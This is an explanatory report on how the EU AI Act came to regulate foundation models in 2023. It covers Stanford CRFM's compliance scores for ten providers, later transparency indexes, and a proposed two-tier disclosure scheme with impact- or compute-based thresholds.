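# Stanford's 2023 Proposals for Foundation Model Disclosure in the EU AI Act

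## What was the EU trying to settle about foundation models in 2023?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and EU lawmakers reached political agreement on it in December 2023. In the months before that agreement, they were still arguing about what the law should require of companies that build foundation models, which are AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that learn from very broad data and can do many different jobs. In June 2023, researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published a study of how far AI companies already met the European Parliament's draft rules. In December, a week before the agreement, they published their own proposal, based mainly on disclosure.

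### Models, providers and the firms downstream

CRFM introduced the term "foundation model" in a 2021 paper. *Byte by byte*, a study of lobbying on the Act by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes the paper's definition of foundation models as models trained on broad data "that can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks". The European Parliament later used most of that wording in its own draft.

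Most people use foundation models through products built by other companies. For example, a small firm might build software for ranking job applicants on GPT-4. OpenAI is the provider of the model, and the small firm is a downstream provider. The firm typically uses GPT-4 through an API, which lets its software send requests to a model running on machines the firm doesn't control. It never sees the training data. If the model is biased against some group of applicants, the firm can test for that bias from outside but can do little to remove it from the model.

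The Commission's 2021 draft had rules for the small firm but none for OpenAI. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, describes how the Commission sorted AI by level of risk, banning certain uses and setting stringent rules for others. Recruitment is one of the "high-risk" uses, so the firm would have had to assess and reduce the risks of its software. GPT-4 has no particular intended use, so it had no obvious place in a scheme based on uses.

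Governments noticed the gap within months, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) traces their first responses. Slovenia, chairing the governments' talks in late 2021, added an article that left general-purpose AI outside the law unless someone marketed it for a use the law covered. France, chairing in 2022, instead proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might be used in high-risk systems. The governments' joint position of 6 December 2022, adopted the month after ChatGPT came out, kept the French idea and left the details to later Commission rules.

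### Three institutions and one text

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts legislation. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the national governments, must then agree on the text. The Council's presidency rotates among member states every six months, and Spain held it in the second half of 2023. Once Parliament and the Council have each adopted a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed talks called a trilogue, where the Commission officially acts as a neutral mediator.

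The political trilogues on the AI Act took place on 14 June, 18 July, 2–3 October and 24 October 2023, with a fifth due on 6 December, according to a presidency note of 24 November (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). Belgium would take over the presidency in January 2024 and European elections were due that June, so a failure in December could have delayed the law by a year or more.

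Parliament proposed the most demanding text. In March 2023 its lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, had suggested that systems producing complex text without human oversight should count as high-risk. Conservative members objected that this would cover many harmless activities. The resulting text created a separate category for foundation models, with its own list of duties in a new Article 28b. The full Parliament adopted the position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*.

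Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, goes through Article 28b point by point in the version that two parliamentary committees agreed in May. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), the full Parliament changed nothing in the committees' text. Every provider of a foundation model would have had to:

- identify and reduce the risks it could foresee to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and to democracy, the rule of law and the environment
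- examine its data sources for suitability and bias
- reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity
- follow sustainability standards
- write technical documentation for the firms building on the model
- register the model in an EU database

Providers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

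That last duty is a disclosure requirement because it obliges a provider to give information to someone, in this case the public. The cybersecurity duty is a substantive requirement. It would require the security itself, so a company could publish every fact about its security and still breach the duty. The two kinds can overlap. A duty to report test results, for example, would also require a company that has run no tests to run some. The audience matters too, since a document that goes only to downstream firms or to a regulator doesn't help an outside researcher.

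Parliament explained why it put duties on the model's provider in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the official publication of the June 2023 text, cites the complexity and "unexpected impact" of foundation models, the downstream provider's lack of control over their development, and the resulting imbalance of power. Members also wrote that these duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems.

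### Where the two-tier idea came from

The Council and Parliament had both moved beyond the 2021 draft, but in different directions. The Council, which represents the member governments, wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses. Parliament wanted to regulate foundation models themselves, before anyone built them into a system, and to impose the same core duties on all of them. Some governments thought Parliament's approach was far too broad.

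The Commission proposed a two-tier compromise at the trilogue of 2–3 October. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relays unnamed sources' account of it. Good practices, such as documentation, testing and checking of sources, would apply to all foundation models. Models with "significant impact" would face further obligations, perhaps evaluations or third-party audits. The criteria for separating the tiers were undecided, though one source thought size might be one of them.

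This evidence is third-hand, since Open Future, a group that works on open-source policy, was quoting a newsletter that quoted the news service Contexte. But TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* also credits the Commission, citing a Parliament official. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the tiers to Parliament, and the June text did put extra duties on generative models. However, that text divided models by what they produce, while the October plan divided them by how much they matter. Open Future thought the plan resembled a policy paper it had published in July. Whoever proposed the two-tier structure, negotiators were discussing it about two months before the Stanford proposal appeared.

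Spain, which held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, took up the idea and at first made it more elaborate. Its note of 17 October set out possible compromises, including special treatment for "very capable" foundation models and for general-purpose AI used at scale. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, describes the plan as three-tiered, with transparency duties for all foundation models in the lowest tier.

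By 5 November Spain had a draft text. According to Taylor Wessing, it would require all providers to document what their models could and could not do and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and submit to audits. The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the law taking effect, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself. A companion proposal two days later would give the Commission exclusive power to investigate and enforce some of these duties, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

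### The revolt of the three largest states

The talks then broke down on 9 or 10 November (accounts differ). France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly left a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper. Its central proposal was "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report published by Inquirer as *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Under the terms described in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would publish technical sheets with information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. They could face sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code. The governments argued that the risks lie "in the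 application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", which was also the reasoning behind the 2021 draft.

Even the states most hostile to regulation accepted some disclosure, but they rejected a legal duty with penalties from the start and any stricter tier of obligations above it.

Industrial policy played a large part. France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young developers that their governments hoped would compete with American companies. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told TIME that regulation "should target applications, not infrastructure". Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned part of it, warned that the Act could "kill" the company. He had also helped organise an open letter in June in which more than 150 executives predicted "disproportionate compliance costs" for companies developing and using foundation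 models. The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, worried that very large firms could cope with rules that a company the size of Aleph Alpha could not.

That worry is more justified for Parliament's June text, which put the same core duties on providers of every size, than for a tiered law. The Future Society, a policy group, estimated that about ten providers would fall into Spain's top tier, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Aleph Alpha and Mistral opposed the tiers anyway. So did developers within the trade association DigitalEurope, according to a survey of positions that Stanford CRFM published with its December proposal. The American companies were divided. Microsoft argued in October for rules on only the most capable models, and within days Google urged negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models.

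### The case against leaving it to downstream firms

European software companies were divided. Stanford CRFM noted that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. Many such firms are downstream providers. If the law regulates only applications, these firms carry the duties, including some they can't fulfil without information from the model's provider. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) argued that the three governments' plan would move compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms, public agencies and other users.

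The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, disputed the claim that risk lies only in applications. In a statement signed by more than 50 experts and institutions earlier in 2023, it argued that some harm happens while a company is building a model. If a developer violates people's privacy when it gathers training data, rules about how the model is later used will not address that violation. This argument seems stronger than the opposing one, at least for data. For a harm such as a biased hiring decision, both the model and its use contribute, and the case for regulating the provider depends more on who is able to fix the problem.

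The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said exempting foundation models would go against the spirit of the Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Future of Life Institute and groups representing creative workers wanted binding requirements, and several organisations favoured tiered requirements. Others thought even Parliament had asked for too little. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, said Parliament's text covered these models only "to a limited extent".

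Industry had far more access than civil society to senior European Commission officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings that these officials held on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. The counts don't show whether the meetings changed anyone's mind.

### From the November compromise to the deal

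On 19 November, a day after the joint paper, the Commission presented a softer version of the two tiers. Most providers would have light duties, mainly documenting their models, and the most powerful models would also come under a code of conduct that TIME described as non-binding. The text also replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" (GPAI model), the term used in the final law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, had already called a deal with almost nothing for smaller models "an absolute no go". Parliament's negotiators did not rule out a code, but they wanted basic legal obligations alongside it, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

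Spain's next draft, a Council of the European Union presidency note dated 28 November, moved partway towards them. It proposed binding duties at both levels, with codes of practice as one way for providers to show compliance. All providers would evaluate their models, document them, inform downstream firms and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" would also assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. A new AI Office inside the Commission would oversee the system.

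The draft had two numerical thresholds for the upper tier, and a model could qualify under either. One was 10²⁶ floating-point operations of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for what the model can do. The other was 10,000 registered business users in the EU, as a proxy for how widely businesses use it.

The fifth trilogue opened on 6 December and ended in a provisional agreement on Friday, 8 December. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes transparency duties for GPAI models in general and stricter duties for high-impact models with systemic risk.

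## Did AI companies meet the European Parliament's draft rules?

AI companies mostly did not meet the draft rules, judging by what they had published. Stanford researchers Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Daniel Zhang and Percy Liang graded ten providers against the draft in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, published on 15 June 2023, the day after Parliament adopted its position. The best provider scored 36 out of 48, and three scored under a quarter of the maximum. The researchers also argued that companies could do far better with modest effort, but this is harder to establish than the fact that they fell short.

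### From 22 requirements to a score out of 48

The researchers extracted 22 requirements for foundation model providers from Parliament's text. They graded the 12 that they thought they could judge from public information, in four groups:

- **Data:** the sources, how the provider vets them, and the use of copyrighted material
- **Compute:** the resources used in training, and energy
- **The model:** capabilities and limitations, risks and mitigations, results on standard benchmarks, and other testing
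- **Deployment:** labelling of machine-generated content, the EU member states where the model is available, and documentation for downstream providers

Parliament's draft had no marking scheme, so the researchers wrote one that scores each requirement from 0 to 4. Their *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance* gives up to four points for compute: one for the model's size, one for training time and hardware, one for training compute in FLOPs, and one for context such as who supplied the computers. For copyright, it gives one point for a vague acknowledgement and four for a detailed separation of copyrighted from other data.

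The two lead authors independently scored one flagship model from each provider on all 12 requirements. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74. This suggests that they understood the rubric in much the same way, but it doesn't show whether the rubric was a good interpretation of the law. All four authors then settled the final scores in a panel discussion.

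### Who scored what

| Provider | Score out of 48 | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face/BigScience | 36 | 75% |
| EleutherAI | 29 | 60% |
| Google | 27 | 56% |
| OpenAI | 25 | 52% |
| Cohere | 23 | 48% |
| Stability AI | 22 | 46% |
| Meta | 21 | 44% |
| AI21 Labs | 8 | 17% |
| Anthropic | 7 | 15% |
| Aleph Alpha | 5 | 10% |

The top score went to BLOOM, an open language model from BigScience, a research collaboration led by the company Hugging Face. The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act* reported that GPT-NeoX, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, came second. Google's PaLM 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA were in the middle. Germany's Aleph Alpha scored lowest.

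Providers generally scored 0 or 1 out of 4 in four areas: copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and evaluation. Few said anything about the copyright status of their training data, and they reported energy use and emissions unevenly. Many listed risks, but relatively few described what they had done about them or whether it had worked. Klyman found this gap the most worrying, telling Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* that outsiders "cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are". Providers also rarely tested for malicious use or robustness. This was partly beyond any one company's control, because researchers had not agreed on how to run such tests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy director, said at a July panel covered in Stanford HAI's *Analyzing the European Union AI Act* (2023) that there were no great ways to evaluate "even one aspect of bias"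 robustly.

Open and closed providers fell short on different requirements. An open release lets outsiders download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it themselves. A closed provider keeps the weights private and sells access. EleutherAI, which released its model openly, scored 19 out of 20 on data and compute but only 10 out of 28 on the other requirements. PaLM 2, a closed model, scored 11 out of 12 on deployment but only 16 out of 36 on the rest.

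### Could one company do all of it?

Bommasani and colleagues argued that compliance was within reach by combining the scores of OpenAI and Hugging Face. Taking the higher of the two scores for each requirement gave a total of 42 out of 48, or 87.5%. Hugging Face alone scored 36, so OpenAI's higher scores added only six points. OpenAI alone scored 25.

However, no company scored 42. The combined score shows that each of those points was achievable by at least one company, but a single company may not be able to earn them all. The Stanford researchers noted that open release makes it harder to monitor or control how people use a model. If Hugging Face earned its data points by being open and OpenAI earned its deployment points by being closed, no single company could earn both sets.

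Under the rubric, this conflict seems fairly small. The data and compute scales don't require a provider to release its weights, so OpenAI could have published GPT-4's training compute and kept the model private. The deployment scales mostly reward statements and documents, which an open provider can also produce. The AI blogger kaitchup, in *A study by Stanford University*, thought that BLOOM lost points mainly for not naming the member states where it was available, and that these points would be easy to get. Labelling is harder for an open provider, because OpenAI can label whatever its own service produces, but Hugging Face can't force someone who has downloaded BLOOM to do the same. That requirement is worth at most four points, one of which is for a technique such as watermarking, which builds a detectable signal into the output.

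So one company probably could have scored about 42. But the combined score is little help in judging whether a leading commercial developer could do the same without too much harm to its business. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons for withholding details of the model's size, hardware, training compute and data. The Stanford researchers thought disclosure would be commercially feasible if providers acted together, through regulation or industry standards. This would help with the worry about competitors, since a rule that binds everyone puts nobody at a disadvantage for obeying it. It would help less with the worry about copyright, because a developer that lists copyrighted works in its training data may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it.

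The Stanford study also describes 42 out of 48 points as "almost 90% compliance", which is misleading as a legal claim. A company that fully met ten requirements and ignored two would score 40 and still be in breach. Even combining the ten providers' best scores on each requirement would not have reached 48, because none of them explained why they could not mitigate their remaining risks, as the draft required.

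### Silence is not the same as a breach

Some of the 12 requirements called for more than disclosure, but the researchers graded them all by what companies had published, so a company with a low score may still have been complying. Parliament's energy provision, for example, would have required providers to design models to use less energy and to let providers log that use, once European standards existed. The rubric gives points for publishing energy use, emissions and related details, so a company that did everything the provision required but kept its figures private could have scored zero. The same is true of vetting data sources. A low score on these requirements does show that outsiders couldn't check compliance, which is a real problem.

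The authors acknowledged much of this. They wrote that their reading of the draft was "not genuine statutory interpretation", noted the limits of public information and invited providers to respond. In Tech Brew's *Stanford*, Zhang said the draft lacked specifics on enforcement and metrics. The project's code repository, Stanford CRFM's *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act*, adds that the final requirements would probably differ.

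Of the ten requirements they left out, two were trivial, such as giving the provider's name. Others were among the most demanding in the draft, including appropriate levels of safety and cybersecurity, and safeguards against generating illegal content. The authors conceded that the scores therefore understate how hard it would be to meet all 22. The omission also weakens their main recommendation, that transparency should be policymakers' first priority. They graded only what was publicly visible, and finding that companies disclose too little doesn't establish that disclosure matters more than security, which they didn't grade.

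The weighting is also hard to defend. Every requirement is worth four points, so naming the member states where a model is available counts as much as explaining its risks. The paper gives no reason for weighting them equally. The total is therefore only a rough summary, and a gap of one or two points between providers probably means little.

kaitchup raised a further objection: every model in the study predated the draft. Developers who had known the rules before training might easily have scored higher, so current practice is poor evidence of how difficult compliance would be. The Stanford authors would presumably accept much of this, since they expected fines to change companies' behaviour. It does mean that neither the low scores nor the combined score of 42 measures the cost of complying.

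### What the researchers recommended

The Stanford researchers first advised EU lawmakers to clarify the draft's vague wording. It required a "description of the model's performance", and they wanted the law or its technical standards to specify accuracy, robustness, fairness and efficiency. They also wanted enforcement agencies to have enough money and technical staff, because they had found that even grading public documents took expertise.

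Their most important addition was disclosure of how people use the models, for example for medical advice or legal documents, which Parliament's draft did not require. They suggested limiting this requirement to the most influential providers to spare smaller companies the burden, just as the EU's Digital Services Act places special duties on very large online platforms. Their December proposal centered on a similar division between providers. At the July panel, Bommasani also called for researchers to have access to models, and Parliament's negotiator Dragoş Tudorache promised to take up the issue.

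The Stanford researchers cited social media as a warning to policymakers outside the EU, because they thought a lack of transparency had led to many of its harms. They also wanted legislators and courts to clarify how copyright applies to both training a model and its output. They thought providers could start by copying the best practices of similar companies, particularly in documentation for downstream developers.

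### After June 2023

The scores quickly became outdated. *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, an October 2023 paper on false statements by AI models, reproduced the scorecard and objected that manual grades need redoing whenever the models change. The Stanford researchers later added a note that their results reflect only June 2023.

Bommasani and others had by then started a broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It gives companies one point for each of 100 indicators they meet, such as disclosing the wages of data workers. It does not test compliance with any law. In the first edition, published in October 2023, ten companies scored an average of 37. Meta scored highest, with 54, and Amazon lowest, with 12, according to Fortune (2023). Meta had ranked seventh in the June assessment, but the Index graded a newer model, Llama 2, on different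 questions.

The average score rose to 58 in May 2024, when *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators. Instead of searching for public documents, as it had in 2023, the team asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts they had never published. Each company made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, so the improvement was real, though the Index prompted much of it.

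The average then fell to about 41 in December 2025, across 13 companies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, interpret this as a reversal of the earlier progress. However, they kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, often with a stricter standard. The averages alone can't show how much of the 17-point fall came from companies and how much from the new test. Some separate evidence suggests a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

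Comparing topics is safer than comparing totals, and the areas that were weak in June 2023 were still weak in 2025. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. Twelve published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Only three reported how well their mitigations worked. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document for showing compliance with the final Act, averaged 11.2 points more than the others. However, Wan and colleagues thought the code was too recent to have affected the scores.

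IBM's result also shows that a commercial company can disclose thoroughly. The company scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, with a model whose weights anyone can download. It earned every point on data, compute and other inputs, and 33 out of 36 on use and deployment. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have reasons to want this information, and it put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at only $10 million. By contrast, developers were most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute.

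There appears to be no 2026 edition of the Index as of early December 2026. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an October audit of what developers disclose about the main training stage of 41 model releases, still used indicators from the 2025 Index. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and found uneven progress in public reporting on how models affect society. At least one company has changed its practice on training data since the 2025 scores. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was publishing training data summaries to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

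## What did the Stanford researchers propose?

On 1 December 2023, a week before the deal, Stanford CRFM published *Towards compromise*, by Rishi Bommasani, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Daniel Ho, Marietje Schaake and Percy Liang. Bommasani and Liang had also worked on the June study. Ho is a law professor who advised the US government on AI, and Schaake was a member of the European Parliament until 2019. *Towards compromise* proposed two tiers of duties. Every commercial provider would publish a standard report about its model. Providers of models with large effects on society would have further duties, such as securing their models and giving outside auditors access.

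The researchers offered the proposal as a compromise that the negotiators might accept, and wrote that it was not their view of ideal regulation. So if they left a duty out, that doesn't mean they thought it unnecessary.

The researchers built their compromise around disclosure because Parliament, Spain and the three dissenting governments had all accepted some form of it. Providers were also publishing little, and secrecy around earlier digital technologies had let harms continue for years before the EU acted. Disclosure also suited a law based on product safety, and downstream firms needed the information. The researchers summed up their case as "we cannot govern what we cannot see". They proposed no penalties, although sanctions were one of the main disputes.

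### The report every commercial provider would publish

In the generic tier, a provider would register its model in a public EU database and publish a Transparency Report with 14 items. The report would appear on the provider's website, in the database and wherever the provider distributed the model. The researchers also informally estimated the extra cost of each item to a company that already follows basic good practice.

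| Item | What the provider would disclose | Authors' price |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Trade name and any other identifier | Minimal |
| Data sources | Where the data came from | Some cost |
| Data summary | A summary of the data, including its size | Some cost |
| Compute | Computing power in FLOPs, hardware and time | Minimal |
| Environment | Energy and emissions, or who runs the hardware and where | Minimal |
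| Model | Size, and types of input and output | Minimal |
| Model properties | Significant capabilities and limitations | Minimal |
| Risks and mitigations | Foreseeable risks, what the provider did about each, and why any remain unmitigated | Some cost |
| Evaluations | Performance, including on public and industry benchmarks | Minimal |
| Distribution channels | How the model reaches the EU market | Minimal |
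| Member states | Where in the EU the model is available | Minimal |
| Legal documents | Links to licences and terms of use | Minimal |
| Uses | Intended, permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | Minimal |
| Users | Who may and may not use the model | Minimal |

Two more duties would apply where people use the model directly through an interface such as a chatbot. Users should know that they are interacting with AI and which content is AI-generated. The researchers estimated that both duties would have minimal costs.

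The researchers wanted to exempt "very low-resource entities", such as students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups, but didn't work out the details. The generic tier would cover any commercial provider or "well-resourced entity", a term they also didn't define. It would clearly cover a start-up like Mistral, but it's less clear whether it would cover EleutherAI, the non-profit that came second in the June assessment.

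The Stanford researchers described the generic tier as Parliament's own transparency requirements with slight modifications. That is true of most of the table. The text that the European Parliament (2023) adopted in June already required providers to register their data sources, training resources, capabilities, risks, performance and member states, but not their distribution channels, legal documents, uses or users. Parliament also wanted a description of internal and external test results, which the researchers left out of the generic tier.

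Parliament would have made providers explain why any remaining risks "cannot be mitigated". The Stanford researchers proposed changing this to why the risks "are not mitigated", which would let a provider answer that a fix was possible but too expensive. This requirement is weaker, but it may produce more honest answers.

The Stanford researchers also proposed changing the data summary. Parliament wanted generative AI providers to summarise their use of copyrighted training data, whereas the researchers wanted every provider in the tier to summarise all its training data. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) later pointed out that their proposal dropped the specific reference to copyright. Outsiders would learn more about the data in general, but a novelist might still be unable to tell whether a company had used her books.

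### Would it cost as little as the authors said?

The researchers argued that disclosure should take little extra work because developers already know the facts they would publish. A developer tracks its compute because it has to pay for it, chooses its own data sources, and tests its models before deciding what to sell. The researchers challenged companies that complained about the burden to say which items were especially onerous.

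The researchers acknowledged that their cost estimates leave out legal staff and depend on how later rules and standards interpret each item. For example, they called the cost of evaluations minimal, partly because they expected cheap third-party testing to be available by the time the law applied. But they also wanted the AI Office and standards bodies to set minimum standards for evaluations. If those standards required new tests, companies could have to spend a lot, whereas publishing scores they already have costs almost nothing.

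For data sources, the researchers acknowledged that a company might need a legal review because disclosure could expose it to liability. The "some cost" in the table may cover the review, but losing a lawsuit could cost much more. Whether this counts against the proposal is debatable, since helping people find out that a company used their work unlawfully is arguably one purpose of disclosure.

The prices also don't include the value of secrecy. OpenAI could have reported GPT-4's training compute for almost nothing, but chose to withhold it. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper from October, asked lawmakers to protect trade secrets and security-relevant data from "disproportionate disclosure". It proposed that providers disclose their risk policies and practices, but not the specific risks.

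*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose authors include Bommasani, Ho and Liang, argues that publishing what competitors already know does little damage, and that companies can give more sensitive information to the government alone. It says general descriptions of risks can be public, but a specific vulnerability should be reported first to those who can fix it. The 2023 Transparency Report had no confidential section of this kind.

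The paperwork for most items does seem "minimal", but the researchers didn't show that the total cost would be small. Their claim is stronger as a comparison with Parliament's text, since a small provider would avoid duties such as running a quality management system and keeping technical documentation available to authorities for ten years.

Whether that is too lenient depends on how much testing small providers should do. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, also argued for lighter rules for less important models. But because a small firm's model can still end up in a high-risk product, the paper proposed that every provider identify risks, test and document, with less rigorous testing for smaller providers. The Stanford generic tier would require providers to report risks and performance, which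 would push them to do some testing, but it would not separately require them to test for danger.

### What high-impact models would add

Providers of high-impact models would add three things to their public reports: which behaviours they permit, restrict and prohibit in the model, how the model performs on risk categories the AI Office chooses, and how they manage risk. They would also have seven duties outside the report.

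The researchers took three of these duties almost word for word from Article 28b of Parliament's text: vetting datasets, saving energy and building in safeguards against unlawful content. Parliament had applied the data and energy duties to every foundation model and the content duty to every generative one. The Stanford proposal would apply all three only to high-impact models.

The researchers also took their cybersecurity requirement from Parliament, but made it more concrete. They replaced an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity with controls on physical and digital access to model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. Providers would also have to monitor the outside code that their systems rely on.

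The other three duties replaced parts of Parliament's text. Providers would carry out internal red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and report the results to the AI Office. They would give approved independent auditors enough access to examine the model. They would also report adverse events, or harms that occur after release, to a central government platform that users and other outsiders could also use. The researchers credited red-teaming to the October 2023 US executive order on AI, external auditing to Spain's position and academic work by Guha and colleagues, and adverse event reporting to the same academic work.

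The Stanford researchers replaced Parliament's general duties to reduce foreseeable risks and to reach appropriate levels of performance and safety with ways of learning more about risk. Suppose red-teaming shows that a high-impact model often gives dangerous medical advice. The provider would have to tell the AI Office, and auditors could check the finding, but the proposal contains no general duty to fix the problem. Parliament's draft included such a duty, although its wording was so vague that enforcing it might have been difficult.

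External auditing was probably the hardest of the new duties for companies to accept. Google had already argued that compulsory outside testing, regardless of identified risk, would be unworkable because there were too few qualified testers and the same people might see several competitors' secrets. The Stanford researchers wanted the AI Office to certify auditors and decide case by case how much access they needed. This would address the confidentiality concern better than the shortage of testers.

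In 2023 the Stanford proposal asked for reports of "adverse events or other harms" without defining either. Adverse event reporting has a longer record in other fields, including aviation and vaccines. Its main benefit, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, is that regulators can learn about harms that nobody predicted. It also costs companies relatively little, since they report only when something happens. However, compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, and a broad definition of an event can leave regulators with too many trivial reports. The California report later recommended starting with a narrow set of harms.

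The researchers said they couldn't confidently estimate the cost of the high-impact tier, though they expected it to be small compared with the cost of building and running such models. This is plausible for GPT-4, but it assumes that a model with a large impact is also expensive to build and run.

### Impact or compute?

In a hypothetical case, a small team cheaply trains a model and releases its weights, and thousands of firms build it into software that ranks job applicants. A large company uses a thousand times as much compute to train another model, which it sells to a dozen research laboratories. A threshold based on training compute could put only the large company's model in the upper tier, while one based on impact would probably put only the small team's model there. If its model were in the upper tier, the small team might struggle to pay for audits and security.

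According to an industry statement hosted by Hub France IA (2024), a French AI association, negotiators already had a November draft from Spain that used both kinds of threshold, and Spain's October plan had proposed compute as the test for "very capable" models.

The Stanford researchers proposed using impact to sort foundation models into tiers. Their December proposal refers to Bommasani's November post, *Drawing Lines*, for the many possible ways to design tiers. They believed that governments should scrutinise models mainly because of their impact, and that legislators should be cautious because so much about foundation models is uncertain. They complained that debate over the Act too often relied on "phantom societal risks and phantom compliance costs". A threshold of demonstrated impact would at least apply to effects that someone could observe. As a precedent, they again cited the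 Digital Services Act, whose heaviest duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU.

They suggested several measures of a model's use: paying customers, applications built on the model, the total users of those applications, and queries sent to the model. Other measures would count only high-risk uses, including the number of high-risk systems that depended on the model, the people who used them, and the areas they covered, such as recruitment. They didn't propose a number because companies disclosed too little about use for the researchers to choose one sensibly.

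The researchers proposed that the law state the principle and the AI Office set the threshold, with power to change it quickly. They were wary of leaving the threshold to standards bodies, where a few industry representatives might dominate. If nobody had found a satisfactory measure of impact by the time the law applied, around 2025 or 2026, the AI Office could use something else.

The use of open models is harder to track. A company that sells access can count its customers and queries, but the small team in the example may not know who downloaded its model. The researchers proposed requiring downstream developers to declare which foundation models they use. They compared this to citation in scientific papers. An author can't track everyone who reads a paper, but later papers cite it, and a service such as Google Scholar can count the citations.

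Parliament's text already required anyone registering a high-risk AI system to name its foundation model, which would be enough to count the recruitment tools in the example. Counting all applications would require declarations from many more firms, most of them outside the high-risk category, and the researchers did not estimate the cost. Firms also have less reason to declare a model than scientists have to cite a paper, so the AI Office would need a way to find firms that didn't declare theirs.

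A more basic objection is that impact can be seen only after release. Google pointed this out in October, adding that user numbers fluctuate and that a few users in critical sectors could still cause large-scale harm. If one of the dozen laboratories could use the second model to design a dangerous pathogen, waiting for it to become popular would be a poor policy.

The main argument for using compute as the threshold is that a company can estimate it before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training, running at its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about a year to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Spain's November draft. A company planning a project that large knows well in advance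 that it will cross the threshold, and the owner of the chips can check the figure without learning how the model works.

Heim and Koessler also argue that compute tracks risk reasonably well. More compute tends to produce more capable models, which people can misuse in more serious ways and which are likely to attract more users. A company that cuts compute to avoid the rules will usually get a weaker model.

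The link is loose, though. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, has only 4.5% as many parameters (weights) as BLOOM, the top scorer in the June assessment, but easily outperforms it. Models can also improve by using more computing power when they answer questions, which training compute doesn't include. And some harms, such as toxic output and leaks of private data, occur in models far below any proposed threshold.

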